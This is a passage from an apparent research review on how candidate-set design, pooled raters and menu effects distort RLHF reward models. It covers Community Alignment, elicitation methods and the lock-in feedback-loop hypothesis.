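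Xu and colleagues suggest converting each pick from a longer list into several paired comparisons. That would not help in the example with 60% and 40% support if the developer records the chosen response as beating each of the others, because the less popular response would still beat each near-copy 40 times for every 30 times it lost. Having raters rank all three responses would help, because 60% of them would place both near-copies above the other response.

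Showing two candidates at a time avoids the split vote, but near-duplicates can still affect the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data and a flexible reward model, paired comparisons rank responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn candidate. The mix of candidates can change this ranking unless all raters share the same rewards. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), increasing a third response's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

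In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) produced a similar reversal with descriptions of Paris. A language model simulated three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. At first, descriptions about romance received the highest average reward, but those about art did after the researchers added near-copies of existing descriptions. The researchers designed the example to show the problem, so it is little evidence of how common the problem is.

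Their remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, and it kept the rewards for Paris roughly stable. But it can't supply missing options. Each response's weight depends on how many possible responses are closer to it than to any other candidate, so if all spiritual replies are missing, the secular replies nearest to them get extra weight in their place.

### Pooling people who disagree

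A reward model can also fail when the menu contains everything people want. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine two raters who compare coffees served at random temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee, but the dataset doesn't record who made each choice. In their simulation, a model trained on the combined choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater liked.

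Shirali and colleagues describe a similar case with summaries of different lengths. The table gives the rewards for three equally common types of rater.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Chance of beating one of the other two at random | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

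Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but a reward model fitted to the pooled picks ranks them first. Many slight preferences can outweigh fewer strong ones because, in the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 1 already gives a 73% chance of being picked, and a difference of 4 raises it only to 98%.

Pooling can also hide disagreement completely. If half of all raters choose hot coffee over iced, everyone may be indifferent, or half may love hot coffee and the other half iced. The two cases look the same when each person picks only once. If raters are asked again, indifferent people will repeat their choice only about half the time, while people with strong tastes nearly always will. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of rater.

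Dumoulin and colleagues compared one rater who likes two things with two raters who each like one. When a simulated rater liked both short and long sentences, the trained language model wrote both. When they mixed picks from a rater who liked short sentences with picks from one who liked long ones, the model often wrote medium-length sentences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing opposite preferences also tended to make reward models learn irrelevant cues such as text format.

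The last training step can turn a small majority preference into nearly uniform output. Suppose the original model writes two kinds of response equally often and 60% of raters prefer one of them. The reward difference is then 0.41. With k at 10, the trained model writes the majority's choice about 98% of the time, and the effective number of options falls from 2 to 1.03. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that the share of majority-preferred outputs can grow far larger than the share of people who prefer them. It proposes a different penalty that would keep the two shares in proportion.

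Proportional output still gives many people the wrong response. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people, while giving each answer in proportion disappoints everyone about half the time. They instead attach an anonymous ID to each rater's picks and learn a set of features that all raters share, with separate weights for each person. For the bereavement replies, the shared features would be brevity and spiritual tone, and each person would have their own weights, a and b. The system could then estimate a new user's weights from a few picks.

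Their analysis also shows that more picks from the same raters can't remove all the error in predicting other people's preferences, but recruiting more raters can reduce it. In the bereavement case without spiritual replies, however, extra raters reveal nothing about b.

### When the menu changes the judgment

The cat lovers want the same thing whether or not "feline" is on the menu, and the error is in the formula. But a menu can also change people's judgments. A rater may find the same reply warm next to a cold one and distant next to an affectionate one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for one, so the wording, the order and irrelevant alternatives can affect their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests whether raters notice when researchers secretly switch the response they chose.

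People can change their picks even when the menu stays the same, so inconsistency alone doesn't prove that the menu had an effect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They favoured the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. To show a menu effect, a test would need to find more inconsistency when the alternatives change than when they stay the same.

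Some variation in a person's choices across contexts may also be reasonable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accepts that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that a developer can justifiably use it for training.

### Choosing a remedy

A disappointing reward model doesn't reveal which of these problems caused its errors, but a developer can test for each one.

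| Problem | Possible test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing options | Ask raters to write the reply they wanted and look for anything similar among the candidates | Generate more varied candidates, for example with negatively correlated sampling |
| Misdescribed options | Compare the log with what was on the screen | Record what people actually saw and discard picks from unknown menus |
| Menu effects on judgment | Show the same two responses with different alternatives and in a different order | Randomize the order and vary the alternatives |
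| Pooled raters | Give each person several related comparisons and see whether their picks form consistent groups | Keep anonymous rater IDs and fit separate weights |

Fixing one problem may have no visible benefit if another remains. Suppose that b is 2 for half of the raters and −2 for the other half, and the developer adds spiritual replies to candidate sets that previously had none. When the two replies in a set are equally long, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second choose the spiritual one, which is 50% overall. A pooled reward model would estimate b as 0, and the developer might conclude that adding the new candidates had wasted money. With rater IDs, the developer could use the same picks to identify two groups with strong and opposite preferences. Adding IDs to the original dataset would not have been enough, because b would still have cancelled for every rater.

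## Preference datasets as a test of narrow candidate sets

Zhang and colleagues devised the bereavement example, in which raters never see a spiritual reply, as a hypothetical. They also measured how often real candidate sets have such gaps. For their paper at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, they surveyed 15,000 people, tested 21 language models and built a preference dataset called Community Alignment.

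### What people chose and what models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday chatbot requests, such as one for help talking to one's mother, and picked one of four responses to each.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote all four responses. One was its ordinary answer. For the other three, the researchers asked it for answers that reflected different values, then selected one for each end of a value dimension and a balanced one in between. The menu was more varied than Llama's usual output, but still limited to what Llama could write on request.

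For 70% of the requests, the responses varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family and authority) to secular-rational values (reason and individual choice). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions).

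Zhang and colleagues scored picks on two dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational and survival versus self-expression. A traditional or survival response scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. They then averaged each person's scores. People in every country differed widely on both dimensions, but the five national distributions looked much the same, so a developer could find most of this disagreement within a single country.

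The 21 models answered the same requests freely, and a judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people had preference scores at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

The other 59% of people may still like the models' answers. Llama's ordinary answer got 61% of picks in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. The main analysis leaves these picks out because the ordinary answer usually expressed the same values as one of the other three, so those values appeared twice on the menu. Including these picks shifts people's scores towards self-expression but leaves them balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

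Leaving them out also makes each person's score less reliable. If the two dimensions were equally common, an American saw about seven requests on each and had only about three picks left on each after the exclusion. If someone chose at random among the three remaining responses, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the spread among people is probably such noise, so the 41% figure is less certain than the general finding that people differ from one another more than models do.

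### How often a set of four contains a traditional answer

Preference datasets rarely offer more than four candidates at a time. When models generated four answers independently at temperature 1, on average 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional answer and 30% at least one survival answer.

If p is the chance that a single draw is traditional, the chance that none of the four draws is traditional is (1 − p)⁴. Solving 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15 gives a p of about 4%. The same calculation gives about 8.5% for survival answers.

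Zhang and colleagues then tried negatively correlated sampling by asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The instruction named no particular values, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60% and the share with a survival answer to 53%. Matching those shares with independent draws at the rates above would take about 9 responses for survival answers and 23 for traditional answers, and 23 is too many to reasonably ask a rater to read for every request.

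These calculations assume that a traditional answer is equally likely for every request. If the odds vary, independent sampling needs even more draws. In the extreme case, a model would always give a traditional answer to 15% of requests and never to the rest, and more draws would not raise the share of requests that get one above 15%.

One request was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent answers all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one suggested spending just five minutes on the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. GPT-4o could evidently express both attitudes, but independent sampling kept returning its most common response. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase the variety of values.

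Changing the language sometimes changed the answers. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a smaller Llama model wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about free access and saving time in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generating answers in another language and translating them back could also vary a candidate set.

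### Training on narrow and varied sets

To test whether the gaps affect training, Zhang and colleagues used requests from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial subjects, from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each opening request went to up to four models from a pool of 21. If training on PRISM's candidates fails, the reason cannot be a uniform group of users or reliance on one model.

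Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the dataset with the same requests but different candidate responses. Llama 3.3 70B generated the candidates independently in the first version and together in the third, while the second kept PRISM's original responses from the 21 models. A GPT-4o judge replaced the human raters and always picked the response that best expressed one chosen value. The researchers then used these picks to steer two Llama models towards that value and had the same judge compare their answers with those of the unmodified models.

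The table shows how often the judge preferred the larger Llama model after direct preference optimization. A result of 50% means training had no effect.

| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent candidates | 21 models, independent candidates | One model, candidates written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
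| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The researchers tried four methods on two models for each of the four values, for a total of 32 comparisons. Candidates written together gave the best result in 31 of them. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples in its prompt.

When the judge saw no difference in values between candidates, the researchers broke the tie at random, so some picks in the narrow datasets were noise. Adding 20 more models helped much less than asking one model for varied answers, which is consistent with different models tending to express similar content.

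Some of the comparisons may be unfair to the narrow datasets. With one of the four methods, some models started refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers prevented this by penalizing changes from the original model more strongly. The narrow datasets often needed a stronger penalty, which could have lowered their win rates. This is less of a concern for the figures in the table, because the penalty was the same for three of the four values.

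Community Alignment applies the technique to human raters. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first request in a conversation, people chose among one ordinary answer and three responses that Llama had written together. For later requests, Llama wrote all four responses together.

The typical rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests. A developer can therefore study how people disagree about the same responses and estimate each rater's preferences separately, which was not possible with the pooled bereavement data.

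### What varied options can still miss

The same GPT-4o judge picked the training responses and evaluated the trained models. The failures with narrow datasets are more convincing as a result, because training failed even by the standard used to choose the data. But the successes show only that the models learned to express what GPT-4o classifies as traditional or survival values, which makes them weaker evidence. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge matched their labels 86% of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% for survival versus self-expression values.

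The simulated rater also chose responses based on a single value, whereas a person may pick one because it is clearer, funnier or more accurate. A model would probably learn less about values from the same number of comparisons by real raters.

Testing only two dimensions has a similar effect. A method that misses two such broad divisions probably misses narrower ones too, but it may capture both and still miss others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for negatively correlated sampling is weaker than their evidence against independent sampling. They asked for diverse values and then measured diversity of values, which favours negatively correlated sampling. Someone who wants the chatbot to ask a question before giving advice may get four responses that differ in moral outlook, none of which includes a question.

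Even for these two dimensions, 40% of the sets that models wrote together had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer. The model also controls the wording of views it rarely writes. One of Llama's replies to the procrastinating user began "As someone who values productivity", which sounds more like role play than a helpful answer. For the final dataset, the researchers told Llama to leave out such openings. If religious raters reject a religious reply because it is stilted, a reward model may learn that they prefer secular replies.

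The choice of raters can also leave gaps. Community Alignment's raters needed some English, even to judge responses in Hindi or Portuguese. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. The researchers selected a group of 2,215 raters that is more balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education.

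### Letting people do more than pick

When every response on a menu is poor, ratings can show this, but a pick shows only which response was the least bad. In PRISM, people rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so a developer can tell four bad responses from four good ones.

The rating scale also affects what a model learns. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses for qualities such as toxicity. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on an agree-or-disagree version of the same ratings. Keeping every rater's judgment reduced it about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Both methods preserve more of people's opinions about the responses they saw, but neither can capture their opinions about responses they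 weren't shown.

A "none of these" option would directly record a gap in the candidate set if people could use it whenever they wanted something else. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) includes such an option but reserves it for cases where both responses are seriously flawed. If both follow the request without a critical error, raters must choose one. Someone who wanted a spiritual reply but got two competent secular ones would have to pick one of them.

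Zhang and colleagues used a more open version in a pilot study of about 1,000 people, roughly 200 in each country. Participants who liked none of the options could describe the response they wanted, and everyone wrote their own answers to four other requests. The researchers used these texts to check which differences in values mattered most, then focused on those when designing the options for the main survey of 15,000 other people.

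Written reasons can also reveal what the responses lacked, but only if the question prompts raters to mention it. HelpSteer3-Preference asks raters to explain in one or two sentences why one response is better than the other, which keeps their attention on the responses they saw. PRISM asked people what an ideal conversation would have looked like and what was missing. They wrote 29 words on average, and one complained that the model had not asked any questions. Raters in Community Alignment explained 44% of their choices. The researchers relied on human audits to catch careless explanations, and they suspected that AI had written some of these.

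Rewriting goes further, because people write the response they wanted instead of describing it. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewriting with ranking and with the team's own tool. Raters using the tool find the first wrong word in a response and either choose a replacement from the model's 20 most likely options or type one. The model then regenerates the rest of the response. Three people used all three methods, each on a different third of 21 requests for image descriptions.

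| | Ranking four responses | Rewriting one response | Correcting the first error and continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per request | 336 seconds | 681 seconds | 330 seconds |
| Mean time per request | 684 seconds | 711 seconds | 516 seconds |
| Requests with an acceptable response | 11 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Reported workload (0 to 10) | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Change in how surprising the model finds the text | −0.8% | +36.3% | +0.9% |

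Ranking's median time was half that of rewriting, but on nearly half of the requests none of the four responses was good enough. The total time per acceptable response was about 22 minutes for ranking and 12 for rewriting. These figures are rough because there were only three raters and each method used different software. Ranking does, however, produce more comparisons for training a reward model.

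The last row matters most for diversity. Yang and colleagues want corrected text to stay close to what the model would have written because this suits their training methods. But a developer who wants to learn about preferences outside the model's usual range may need the less predictable text that people write themselves. In everyday use of the correction tool, the model generated 97% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in accepted responses, while people picked 2.1% from its suggestions and typed 0.9%. People can type text the model would not suggest, but the tool also shows them a new menu at every correction.

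Rewrites can also help train models to revise. *HelpSteer3* (2025) pairs human edits with written feedback. It collects several comments on each response, partly so that a model trained to imitate them will produce more varied feedback.

### Asking people what they want

A developer can also ask about preferences before showing any responses. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for people to judge. It then used the transcript to predict the person's decisions on new cases. Some of the 388 participants instead described their preferences in a paragraph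 or labelled existing examples.

GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed also counted. For articles, the questions also worked significantly better than having people label examples. People found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. Participants' pay averaged $12 an hour, or about a dollar for five minutes.

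The paragraphs people wrote about their preferences were often incomplete or wrong. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Similarly, in PRISM, how important people rated qualities such as creativity in a survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. Written preferences therefore can't simply replace reactions to actual responses.

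Questions can influence people too, as the writing experiments showed. To test for this, Li and colleagues compared the decisions of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. But with only 20 to 30 people per method in each subject, they could easily have missed a small effect. They also didn't compare questioning with picking among chatbot responses, so the experiment doesn't show which would be better for training a reward model.

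In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) choose questions more systematically. A language model first lists features that might matter, and a statistical method then selects the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most. This approach outperformed earlier methods in their user studies. However, a feature that the language model leaves off its list is like a response missing from a candidate set, because the statistical method has no basis for selecting a question about it.

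*PLURAL* (2026) uses a language model to turn people's answers to an international values survey into requests, each with a preferred and a rejected response. These preferences don't depend on which responses a chatbot usually gives. But the model has to guess how a general value would affect a particular conversation. This is risky, because Zhang and colleagues found that Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries clearly in the World Values Survey but hardly at all when people choose chatbot responses to everyday requests.

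### Whether narrowing feeds on itself

Narrow candidate sets would matter more if models also changed what people want and then learned from those changed preferences. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this feedback loop reinforces existing beliefs until alternatives become marginal or disappear, an outcome it calls lock-in.

The formal model has one AI and N − 1 people, who all estimate the same unknown number from repeated noisy measurements. In each round, the AI combines everyone's estimates and tells people the result, which they combine with their own measurements. The AI weights each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's stated confidence by λ₂.

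People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinions. Suppose the AI gives each of 100 people's confidence a weight of 0.2, and each person gives the AI's confidence the same weight. The AI's total is 20 times one person's confidence, and each person adds a fifth of that total, so their shared opinion returns with four times its original confidence. This feedback multiplies with each round, while measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so early errors become impossible to correct. If both weights are 0.05, the opinion returns with a quarter of its original confidence and the feedback fades away.

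Qiu and colleagues prove that estimates approach the truth if (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is at most 1, and settle on a wrong value otherwise. With a million users, even very low trust seems enough to cause lock-in. But this assumes the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averages their confidence instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is simply λ₂, so lock-in occurs only if people trust the AI more than themselves. The proof also doesn't establish how wrong the final value will be, so it could be very close to the truth.

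The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, each holding an opinion from a Reddit debate. Another copy acted as an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the 100 copies then updated their views. On all four topics, the opinions started out varied and ended up close together near one extreme.

No people took part, and no model was retrained. The agents were also told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence. Groups that include people may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of AI agents that revised stories lost diversity, while networks that also included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

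The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree that groups related concepts into branches. Their diversity score is high if two concepts picked at random from users' messages usually belong to distant branches. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest branch containing both concepts always held 1,000 concepts, and 1 if only the whole tree ever contained both.

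For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new model version. Qiu and colleagues also followed a few hundred of the heaviest users, and found that version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, though the association was statistically significant on only two.

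The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Each new version differed from the previous one in other ways besides its newer human data, and the site may have attracted different users. A person may also ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without holding narrower views. The researchers also didn't trace these messages into the training of a later model, the step that would complete the loop.

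| Step in the loop | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Models offer a narrow range of answers | Measured in audits and candidate sets |
| Suggestions change what people write and think | Measured in randomized experiments, mostly within one session |
| Raters favour familiar text | Measured in a preference dataset |
| Preference training makes a model's answers less varied | Measured in some models over one round of training |
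| Users' messages become less varied after a new version | Measured on one site, with mixed results and no known cause |
| All the steps reinforce one another over many generations | Formal models and simulations only |

Candidate sets could add to the loop even if people's tastes never change. Suppose a model writes a traditional answer 4% of the time, and training on mostly secular sets reduces this to 2%. The share of four-answer sets with a traditional answer then falls from 15% to about 8%, so the next group of raters gets roughly half as many chances to choose one. The effect would be weaker if the model wrote the candidates together, because a set could then include answers that the model seldom gives by default.

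The loop could also push models apart. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans evaluated four AI systems and then chose one. Their choices differed by party, even though the systems probably differed only modestly in substance. The paper combines this result with training experiments and a simulation to study how feedback from different audiences could make identical models diverge. If that happened, each model could offer its users a narrower range of views while the population remained at least as divided as before.
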